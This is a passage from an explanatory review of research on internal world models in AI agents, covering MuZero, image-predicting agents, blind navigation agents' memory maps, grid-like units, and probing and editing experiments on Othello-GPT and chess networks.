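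For positions typical of the agents' recent play, the decoded Go boards showed the stones accurately, while the Gomoku boards had a few blurry extra stones. The decoded Atari screens showed most outlines but reproduced small moving objects poorly. In Breakout, the ball was missing even when the hidden state came directly from a real observation. In every game, positions from early in training, which the finished agents no longer reached, were decoded less accurately. Errors also grew as g predicted further ahead. After 20 steps, the decoded boards were blurry but still roughly followed the real games. The Atari predictions matched real play for about five steps, the furthest ahead that g had been trained to predict.

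MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of its search tree, so deeper in the tree it can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after someone has won. Decoding a Gomoku search tree produced blurred boards for such positions. Their values nevertheless stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, because the model kept passing the result forward. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the estimate still favoured Black. The model can thus produce a usable value even when the decoded board makes no sense, as one would expect if it is trained only to predict value.

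Guei and colleagues also suggest why MuZero plays so well with an imperfect model. Its search averages value estimates over many imagined positions. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. More search improved play in both board games. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulated.

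The decoded pictures are weak evidence about what other MuZero agents represent, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder jointly with the agent. This pushed the hidden states to become easy to decode into pictures, which ordinary MuZero training does not do. When the researchers varied the strength of this push in Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at the two lower settings and much better at the two higher ones. The game scores showed no matching trend, and stayed between 359 and 384 when the other settings were the same as in the main experiment. A MuZero agent can apparently play Breakout equally well whether or not anyone can recover a good picture from its hidden state.

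### How much the agent relies on its model

MuZero's search uses g before every move, but this does not establish how much the agent's performance depends on the search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined this by removing the search from different stages of training and testing. They compared the variants on eight tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the full program 100 per cent.

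| Where MuZero used its full search | Median performance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead, in training only) | 46.7% |
| To set training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| During training and in the final test | 100% |

Search provided most of its benefit during training. By the end, the preferences from f reflected much of what search had found, and an agent that followed them without searching did nearly as well as one that searched. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, gained strongly from search in the final test. Whether MuZero uses its model therefore depends on the task and on whether the question is about a single move or about how the agent learned to play.

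Hamrick and colleagues also found that the agent's value estimates, like its model, were unreliable for moves it seldom made. When they replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all moves evenly, performance collapsed even when the search used the exact simulator. The random-play test by He and colleagues was informative because it excluded the value estimates and still showed large errors in what remained.

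TD-MPC2, an agent for controlling simulated bodies, learns its model from rewards and values, like MuZero, without reconstructing images. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared the hidden states its model predicted several steps ahead with those it computed from the real observations. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, agreement after ten steps was 97.4 per cent for agents that received exact positions and speeds, but 29.6 per cent for agents that received images. The researchers then discarded the parts that predict rewards, values and actions, and planned with the frozen dynamics alone. Agents with accurate dynamics did as well as before. The image-trained agents' scores dropped sharply on the pole task and on a simple pendulum, so in those agents the discarded parts had been making up for a poor model.

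Accurate reward predictions do not rule out such failures. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined five sizes of TD-MPC2 on a simulated running task. Reward prediction errors were small and nearly the same at every size, but errors in predicting how actions changed the runner's body varied much more, and agents with larger errors of this kind generally ran worse. The largest agent was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting changes to the body, and it performed very badly. These results show only a correlation among five related agents on one task, but value equivalence allows this kind of failure.

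### Models trained to predict images

Other agents learn to predict what they will see. IRIS compresses each video frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next frame's symbols with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually refining noise. Both agents use the model mainly to generate imagined experience for training the policy. Because the training target is the screen, one might expect it to be easier to establish what these models represent than what MuZero's does.

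Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained probes on 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong. The scores are R² values, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse than that.

| Breakout, best layer, linear probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
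| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Nonlinear probes improved these results by at most 0.10, so the encoding is close to linear. Probes on a random network, or with shuffled labels, did worse than guessing the average. But the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence of what the models learned, since a linear probe reads both just as well from the raw image. Li and colleagues' definition excludes facts that an equally simple function can read from the input, so only the ball counts as information the models derived, and they encoded its height poorly. In Pong, probes on both models located the ball much better, with an R² of at least 0.95.

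Zhang also intervened on IRIS in Breakout, pushing its activations along the directions that the probes had found. The further the push, the more the predicted symbols changed, with correlations of 0.96 or above. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations. The result is consistent with that, but pushing further in almost any direction would probably change the output more. Zhang measured how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved to the intended place, and reports no comparison with random directions. Stronger evidence would be a predicted frame in which only the ball had moved, shifting left by the intended amount.

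Finding the ball in a model's activations shows that the model represents the state of the game, but not that it can predict where the ball will go. The same kinds of model predicted this badly in a later test. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five agents that learn from images, including DIAMOND, froze their models and trained new policies entirely inside them. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The original DIAMOND agent scored 19.7 in the real game, and the newly trained policy scored −9.6. For STORM, which has a transformer-based model, the score fell from 18.7 to −21. Balls vanished, changed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off paddles. These faults appeared when an independently trained policy controlled the paddle, whereas the original policies produced consistent-looking games. Similarly, He and colleagues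 found that MuZero's model was most reliable on the agent's own choices.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly provide extra training examples close to what the agent is already doing, while new real experience constantly corrects the model. If so, freezing the model partway through training should hurt the agent. Freezing hurt DIAMOND and DreamerV3, an agent whose model has a recurrent memory, but it did not hurt all five agents, so this explains only part of the gap. Each result also comes from a single training run per agent, although four of the five agents showed the same gap in most of 26 Atari games.

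Vakalis used a single test to check separately whether a model represents the present and whether it predicts the effects of actions. Three copies of LeWorldModel, which learns to predict its own future hidden states from video without any reward, were run on the same running task. A probe could read the runner's current speed from their hidden states, with an R² of about 0.6. It could also detect, from real later observations, how a brief change in the action had altered that speed. When the models had to predict this effect five steps ahead, R² fell to between −3.4 and −6.3, far worse than predicting no effect. Most of the predicted change in the hidden state was in roughly the right direction, but the part that encoded speed was not. Five copies of another model, PreJEPA, also predicted the effects poorly, but with less severe errors. Vakalis therefore recommends checking first that a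 fact is present in the hidden state and then, separately, that the model predicts correctly how it changes.

### Following one change through later predictions

Zhang tested an intervention's effect only on the next prediction. When a model feeds its predictions back into itself, a change may disappear after one step or grow. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore changed an internal representation once and let the model run for eight more steps without further intervention. They tested DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on Crafter (a survival game on a tiled map), CoinRun (a platform game) and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They compared each edited run with an unedited run that had the same actions and random noise, so any difference came from the edit. Because the actions were fixed in advance, the experiment tests how a model uses a representation in its own later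 predictions, not whether the agent's policy would act on it.

In the most direct version, the researchers let a model predict four steps on its own and then replaced some of its activations with those it would have computed from the real observation. In one STORM run on CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the replacement and 61.3 per cent without it. Averaged over the eight later steps, the replacement helped in all nine combinations of model and task, though in five of them the benefit shrank over time. For DIAMOND on the pole task, the average gain was 6.0 points at the step where the activations were replaced and 9.0 points over the later steps.

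These results are good evidence that the replaced activations carry information about the scene and that the model keeps using it. It is much harder to write that information in without a real observation to copy from. Yao and colleagues tried ten methods of working out the edit, including some that run a probe in reverse, from the desired fact to the activations. For DIAMOND in Crafter, the best of them gained 0.9 points at the moment of the edit, against 15.2 for copying. Over the later steps, copying beat the best method in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Some edits were too small, and others pointed in the wrong direction. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 25 helped on validation data but did harm on new data. So a probe that reads a fact accurately may be a poor guide to changing it.

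To find out what carried an edit forward, the researchers reset one part of the model at a time to its value in the unedited copy. In DIAMOND, resetting the newest generated frame removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, the recurrent memory carried the effect, and in STORM, the current hidden state and the stored history each carried part of it. DIAMOND passes only its recent frames from step to step, so a person can look at the images that carry any lasting error about the scene. In DreamerV3, such an error can persist in the unlabelled numbers of the recurrent memory, which someone would have to decode first.

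## Maps in the memory of agents that navigate without sight

Unlike MuZero, a model-free agent with a general-purpose memory has no part reserved for prediction, so nothing in its design suggests that it models its surroundings. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) looked for such a model in an agent that had very little information to build one from.

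### A blind agent in an unfamiliar building

The agent is a simulated cylinder, 20 centimetres wide, that moves through virtual copies of real buildings. At the start of each trip it receives the coordinates of a target, for example five metres ahead and two to the left. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target in at most 2,000 steps. Its only sensor registers its own movement, so it has no camera and no sense of touch. The simulator adds up the sensor's readings, which means the agent always has its exact position and heading relative to the start, but it gets no direct information about walls.

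The agent uses a standard recurrent network whose memory consists of 3,072 numbers and starts empty on every trip. In training, it earned reward for getting closer to the target, measured along the shortest walkable route, and a bonus for arriving. The reward therefore depended on where the walls were, but the agent received no reward during the tests, which took place in 18 buildings it had never entered.

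The blind agent reached the target on 95.1 per cent of these trips. Wijmans and colleagues also scored the efficiency of its paths, dividing the length of the shortest route by the distance travelled and counting failures as zero. The blind agent scored 62.9 per cent, and an agent with a depth camera scored 83.0 per cent. They also programmed a simple "bug" that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits. Even when given the direction to turn at each wall, the bug scored only 46 per cent.

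### Following walls and needing a long memory

The blind agent spent most of each trip near a wall, although the reward favoured direct paths. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that it did this to cope with unfamiliar buildings. When they trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest paths there and did not follow walls, but it never reached the target in a new building. Wall-following alone is poor evidence of an internal model, because the Bug algorithm also follows walls and has no map.

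The researchers then limited the agent's memory to its most recent observations. With only the latest one, it almost never succeeded. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. Like a lesion, this limit provides evidence about use. It shows that the agent relies on information from hundreds of steps ago, but not what that information is. Cutting the memory also puts the agent in a situation it never met in training, so the researchers trained further agents with fixed limits. Those agents did better, but even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

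### Handing the memory to a second agent

In the most informative test, Wijmans and colleagues waited until the agent had reached its target, then copied its memory into a second blind agent of the same design and sent that agent from the same starting point to the same target. They had trained the second agent on many such copied memories, without letting this training affect the first agent.

In unfamiliar buildings, the second agent scored 85.0 per cent for efficiency, 22 points more than the first. Only part of that gain came from the inherited memory. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored 13 points less. It still scored well above the first agent, partly because the researchers had to leave out the 5 per cent of trips on which the first agent failed. The 13-point difference is therefore the fairer measure of the memory's value. In another control, the researchers moved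 an untrained network along the first agent's path and gave the second agent the resulting memory. This helped no more than an empty memory, so the first agent must have learned to store something useful.

The inherited memory helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the target back to the start. It also let the second agent take two kinds of shortcut. The first agent often went down a dead end and came back, and these detours lasted 101 steps on average. The second agent skipped much more of these detours with an inherited memory than with an empty one. It also crossed floor that the first agent had never visited, for example by cutting diagonally across a room instead of following two of its walls. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was still only 0.32 metres on average from the nearest point on the first agent's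 path.

The transplant is good evidence that an internal model exists, and it reveals more about the model's use than decoding does. A decoder trained on correct floor plans may, like any probe, pick up information that the agent never uses. The second agent never saw a floor plan and was rewarded only for reaching its destination, so the memory could help only by improving its route. But the second agent had its own weights, fitted to the first agent's memories, and may have used information that the first agent stored but ignored. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the first agent's memory during a trip and see where the agent went.

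In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) intervened on the memory of an agent that had learned by reward to cross mazes of 10 × 10 squares, seeing only the nine squares around it. Each time the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start with its memory intact. Jin and Jia found ten directions in the activations of its 128 memory units that had correlations above 0.8 with the shape of its path. When they replaced the agent's memory with activations from its best run, it typically settled on a good route after about 50 steps instead of 250. This gain remained when they randomised everything except the directions most closely correlated with the path, but disappeared when they randomised only those directions.

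So the agent used these activations to navigate. However, Jin and Jia had matched them with the shape of a path, not the layout of the walls, so the agent may have stored a route instead of a map. Blocking the route would help distinguish the two, since an agent with a map should find a way round with little further exploration.

### Drawing a floor plan from memory

Wijmans and colleagues examined what the blind agent's memory represents by training a decoder to draw a floor plan from it, showing where the agent could walk. The decoder drew only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The researchers measured overlap, the area that the drawn and true plans share divided by the area they cover together. They also tried the method on an agent with a depth camera, for which they added a second measure, accuracy averaged over walkable and blocked places.

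| Agent and measure | Memory of trained agent | Memory of untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Sighted, overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Sighted, averaged accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

These plans depend partly on what the decoder has learned about buildings, whereas the Khepera robots' maps came straight from stored distances and wheel speeds. When the agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent's memory was necessary for such guesses but, as Wijmans and colleagues point out, not sufficient. The comparison with an untrained network is therefore essential, and it supports the claim that the blind agent's memory represents the layout, at least roughly. For the sighted agent the two measures give conflicting results, and without the control its figure of 40.1 per cent would have suggested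 a better map than the blind agent's. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent with a camera can find easier solutions than building a map, or may need only a sparse one because it can see the details as it goes.

Another decoder used the blind agent's memory to estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier. Its average error was one metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received the memory from a different trip. Its errors were larger for positions on detours, so the memory seems to keep mainly what matters for reaching the target. This helps explain why the second agent skipped the detours.

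A floor plan of this kind is a state representation. The researchers came closest to testing prediction when they switched off the second agent's position sensor, so that it had to track where its own moves and collisions had taken it. After training for this task, the second agent often completed trips of up to five metres with an inherited memory.

Later studies have found partial maps in other kinds of agent, including one that can see and operates outside simulation. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, analysed 262 trips by a physical robot with a camera and found elements of the scene's structure in its memory, as well as fairly precise plans for a short distance ahead. Model-free agents can also navigate without much of a map. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) found memory, planning and spatial encoding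 in simulated foragers, but concluded that they "do not yet use structured maps".

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers decoded maps from a language model moving through a grid. On grids of 11 × 11 squares, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7 per cent of the squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1 per cent. The researchers inferred that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, though a flexible probe may also have computed some of the map itself. The maps became significantly less accurate after the model had reasoned about what to do, so the result of such a test can depend on its timing.

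Designers can reduce the need for a decoder by building the agent's memory as a map. The system in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) learns a graph of places and the moves between them from its observations and actions. The researchers could compare this graph with the real layout edge by edge, and it included every true connection in all four test environments. The graph can also be used to look up the outcome of a move, which makes it a predictive model.

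### Units that respond to collisions

Wijmans and colleagues also found a much more specific representation, that of collisions. The blind agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual. A linear probe applied to the agent's memory was 98 per cent accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision. The researchers compared this with 50 per cent for random guessing, but always giving the more common answer would score higher than that unless exactly half the cases were collisions. A probe restricted to ten of the memory's 3,072 units still reached 96 per cent. The activity of those ten units formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns.

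This shows that a representation of collisions exists and gives a fairly clear idea of what it contains, but the researchers did not silence or change the ten units to test whether the agent uses them. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) ran that kind of test on other navigation agents and found that switching off certain single units greatly changed the agents' behaviour.

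### Units that look like grid cells

Researchers can also identify a unit by its resemblance to a known type of brain cell. Grid cells, in the brain's entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of the regularly spaced points of a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help an animal to track its position from its own movements, a process called path integration, and to work out a direct route to a goal.

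In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a recurrent network on path integration in a simulated square arena. The network received its speed and rate of turning, and learned to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each active around one location, and head-direction cells. In one of its layers, 129 of 512 units (25.2 per cent) developed grid-like activity. The proportion was similar when the researchers retrained the network 100 times. No such units appeared without regularisation, such as dropout, which here silenced a random half of the layer's units at each step.

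Besides noting the resemblance, Banino and colleagues tested whether the layer's activity guides navigation. They built the network into an agent that learned by reward to find a hidden goal and stored the layer's activity whenever it reached the goal. When they replaced the stored activity with the pattern for another location, the agent went straight there and circled the spot. Silencing the most grid-like units in the stored pattern harmed the agent's performance more than silencing units that were not grid-like. The first result shows that the agent uses the layer's activity as a record of where the goal is. Only about a fifth of the units in the layer were grid-like, so the second result is better evidence about those units in particular.

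Banino and colleagues also presented grid-like units as something that emerges "in a generic network trained to path integrate". In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, disputed this after training more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to track position, but few had even one unit that passed a test for grid-like activity. What mattered was the form in which the researchers asked for the answer. Networks that had to output plain coordinates did not develop grid-like units, and neither did those whose simulated place cells had a simple bell-shaped response. Grid-like units appeared when each place cell's target activity was a narrow bump minus a wider one, so that it fell below zero in a ring around the cell's preferred location:

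f(x) = α_E exp(−x² / 2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−x² / 2σ_I²).

Here x is the distance from that location, the σs set the widths of the two bumps and the αs their heights. Such a profile can be broken down into waves, and the strongest wave has a frequency k* given by

k*² = 2 / (σ_E² − σ_I²) · ln(α_E σ_E³ / α_I σ_I³).

Without the wider bump, the strongest component is flat and there is no repeating pattern. When the bumps have equal area and widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the strongest wave repeats every 2π/k*, or about 78 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles that distance. A network that learns to reproduce these targets can pick up the repeating pattern, so its grid spacing reflects the experimenter's settings. In the experiments, wider targets produced wider grid spacing. Nearly every network had only one grid spacing, whereas the brain has several. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the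 simulated place cells varied sizes and several preferred locations each, as real ones have, the grid-like units disappeared, but the networks tracked position just as well.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for grid-like units in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, which derived triangular lattices from the shape of the targets and a ban on negative activity. In the main reply to the new results, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), they argued that grid cells emerge robustly in exactly the conditions where this theory predicts them, and do not emerge where it predicts they should not.

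Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the theory is about the training targets, not path integration. Networks that receive no information about movement can develop grid-like units when trained on the same targets. The researchers they were answering had also released code that produced lattices, though square ones, from bell-shaped targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices vanished when they reduced dropout or changed the learning rate or the optimiser, while path integration remained accurate. Even with favourable targets, grid-like units appeared in only some runs, depending on the target's width.

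Both sides now accept that the choice of target matters. They disagree mainly about whether grid-like units can still be called a natural result of learning to track position. Path integration may still be part of the explanation. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of such theories, models produce several grid spacings only when they combine path integration with a nonlinear objective.

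Grid-like units are an unreliable sign of what a network does. They can appear in a network that does not track its movement, and most of the networks that tracked position well had none. Banino and colleagues avoided this problem by using interventions to test what the activity did in the trained agent, regardless of what had caused the grid pattern to form.

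## The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a network that continues lists of moves in the board game Othello. It receives only the names of the squares on which players have moved, whereas the blind navigation agent received its own position at every step. Othello-GPT earns no reward and learns to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to study a dispute about language models. Some researchers held that these models merely memorise a long list of correlations, while others suspected that they form an internal model of the process behind the sequences.

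### A list of moves without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each square except the four in the centre. It started with random weights and no information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Strategy was no help in predicting these moves, so the best possible prediction gave every legal move the same probability.

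After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before. Memorised games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and a network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions in only 0.02 per cent of cases. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17 per cent.

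A person would need to know the colour of every disc to list the legal moves. A disc may change colour many times after it is placed, and the list of moves played does not show these changes. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether the network tracks them.

### Reading and editing the board

Probes trained on the network's activations classified each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the share of squares that the probes misclassified at the layer with the lowest error.

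| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Testing the probes on an untrained network, like using a control task, helps check whether a probe is computing the board itself. On that network, the nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one. Training the network improved the linear probe's results only a little, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

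They then edited the board. Let x be the activations at the latest move, p(x) the probe's reading of them, and B′ the board that the researchers want the network to represent. They repeatedly applied the step

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x,

where L measures the mismatch between the reading and B′, and α sets the size of the step. This changes the activations until the probe reads B′. One layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on values that the edit has not touched. In one documented case, the next layer restored the original colour of a disc, and the change held only after the researchers had repeated it further on. The best results came from editing five layers in a row.

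The opening position illustrates what such an edit should do. Black discs stand on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where letters name rows and numbers name columns. Black can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. If the edit turns D5 black, C5 and D6 become illegal because they no longer trap a white disc, while F3 becomes legal because it traps E4 on a diagonal. If the network's predictions stayed the same, they would contain three errors: two illegal moves and one omission. The edited position cannot occur in a legal game, since a board with only four discs always has two of each colour.

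Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. The edits reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions from 2.68 to 0.12 for the reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for the unreachable ones. The unreachable positions are the harder test, because the network could not have learned which moves go with them from any game in its training data.

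These experiments address all three questions. The probes show that an internal model exists. The edits show that it represents the board and that the network uses it, since the predicted moves changed to those legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues also measured how much each square's encoded state affected the network's top predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to predict good moves.

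### Mine and yours

The conclusion that the network represents the board nonlinearly depended on the choice of labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or holding one of the opponent's ("yours"). At the best layer, these probes were 99.6 per cent accurate. With the labels black, white and empty, linear probes reached about 75 per cent and nonlinear probes 98.7 per cent.

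A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then c = m · t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the activations encode m and t but not their product. A linear probe has to find weights that make

a · m + b · t + d

positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, so a + b + d and −a − b + d must both be positive. Adding them gives d > 0. A disc is white when m and t differ, so a − b + d and −a + b + d must both be negative, which gives d < 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can compute the product and so translate "mine" and "yours" into colours.

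The linear probes' score of 75 per cent is about what a probe would get by detecting which squares are occupied and guessing their colours. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, and whether a square is occupied follows directly from whether its name is in the list of moves. Guessing the colours of the remaining 47 per cent would get about half of them right, for a total of roughly 76 per cent. The evidence for a model therefore comes from predicting the colours, which the linear probes were failing to do.

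Othello-GPT had a model of the board, but the linear probes were trained to classify discs as black or white. The rules of Othello are the same for both sides, so the labels "mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting legal moves. A researcher who distrusted flexible probes, for the good reasons that Hewitt and Liang gave, might have stopped at the linear results and reported that the trained network tracks the board little better than an untrained one. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and a failed probe rules out only the labels and the form of encoding that someone has tried.

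The new labels also made editing simpler. Li and colleagues had edited the activations in repeated steps, but Nanda and colleagues only had to add the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. The labels also fit the network's internal workings. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and some attend only to every other move, which separates the two players' moves.

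### A chess network trained on human games

Nanda and colleagues' techniques had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games, which left open whether a clear board encoding depends on training with millions of random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million human chess games, written character by character. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with about 75 per cent for an untrained network. Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from its encoding of the board. The share of the network's moves that were legal without that piece rose from about 41 to 92 per cent. The edit also made the encoded positions of other pawns less distinct.

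The chess network also represented the players' skill, which is not shown on the board. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the direction for high skill raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Without this addition, the network had apparently been predicting the moves of weak players, because the random opening looked like weak play.

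### The case for many small rules

In 2024, researchers who tried to trace how Othello-GPT computes its board concluded that it probably uses a "bag of heuristics": many independent rules of thumb, each confined to a small part of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one such rule in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a single unit pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule can go wrong, because occupied squares beside A4 do not always change colour, and other units then have to outweigh it. It also applies only to this part of the board, so a similar line two rows down needs its own rule.

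If the whole network works like this, it may contain no single representation of the board. Many rules would influence the encoding of each square, 64 separate probes would read the results, and the researcher would arrange them in a grid. The editing experiments do not rule this out, because changing the encoded colour of one square would change the input to a few local rules about legal moves. The predictions would then change correctly even if nothing in the network connected the squares.

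Some of Nanda and colleagues' own results also suggest this. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, even when they checked only the squares that made those moves legal. A network that always derived its moves from the board would need the board first. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its moves correctly in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms work in parallel, or that the network makes a quick guess late in the game and refines it using the board.

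Singh and colleagues also found local rules for legal moves. They predicted each unit's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5. They then silenced the units linked to one pattern, such as a certain diagonal that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central area, the square's probability fell by an average of 0.062 when that pattern made it legal and 0.031 when a different pattern did. The units therefore partly do what their trees describe, but Singh and colleagues take the modest effect as a sign that the network has other ways of predicting the same moves.

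Chess provides a more direct challenge. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and tested them against programs that played legal moves meant to provoke illegal replies. One program chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. This should have worked well if the networks relied on what the probe reads, but against every network trained on random games it was less effective than random play. When it did provoke an illegal move from a network trained on one of the three largest datasets, the probe usually still read a board on which that move was illegal, so the network had information that its move did not reflect. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game ran past 150 moves, the longest in their training data, although the rules stay the same.

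Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board a probe extracts has no causal role in most of these networks. Their attacks support the narrower claim that an accurate probe at one layer does not guarantee that the network will follow the rules. They probed only the last layer, where a network has nearly finished computing its move and any board information may be left over from earlier layers. Karvonen found that board probes were most accurate in earlier layers, and the successful edits in Othello-GPT covered several layers.

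### Replies to the many-rules view

Whether a network has a board is a separate question from how it computes one. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and a game lasts up to 60 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time as a person would. It has to work out the current position from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and rough local rules that correct one another may be a reasonable way to do that. The rules for legal moves even seem to presuppose a board. Singh and colleagues' trees test whether particular squares are "mine", "theirs" or empty, and they predicted the units about equally well when the square states were taken from the network's own encoding instead of the real position.

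Rules of thumb also do not explain everything the model does. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which reports on a bachelor's thesis, describes the conditions for flipping more generally, as a given number of discs in a given direction followed by a disc belonging to the other player. Singh and colleagues mention related work on mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Their own trees cannot capture these mechanisms.

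Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the finding depends on one network. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board and that the board features they learned were highly similar. This makes it unlikely that the learned board is an accident of one design or one set of random starting weights. It is weaker evidence against the many-rules view, because models that learn the same game could also arrive at similar collections of rules.

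A 2026 reply addresses the idea of 64 unconnected squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, start from the fact that ordinary linear probes need 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and content. They replaced these with a list of numbers rₛ for each square s and another, f_c, for each possible content c. A full board is then the sum

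B = Σₛ rₛ f_y(s)ᵀ,

where y(s) is what stands on square s. To find out how strongly the activations indicate content c on square s, the probe maps them to a table B and computes rₛᵀ B f_c. The same three content codes serve every square. This probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Edits based on it changed the predicted moves correctly, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once.

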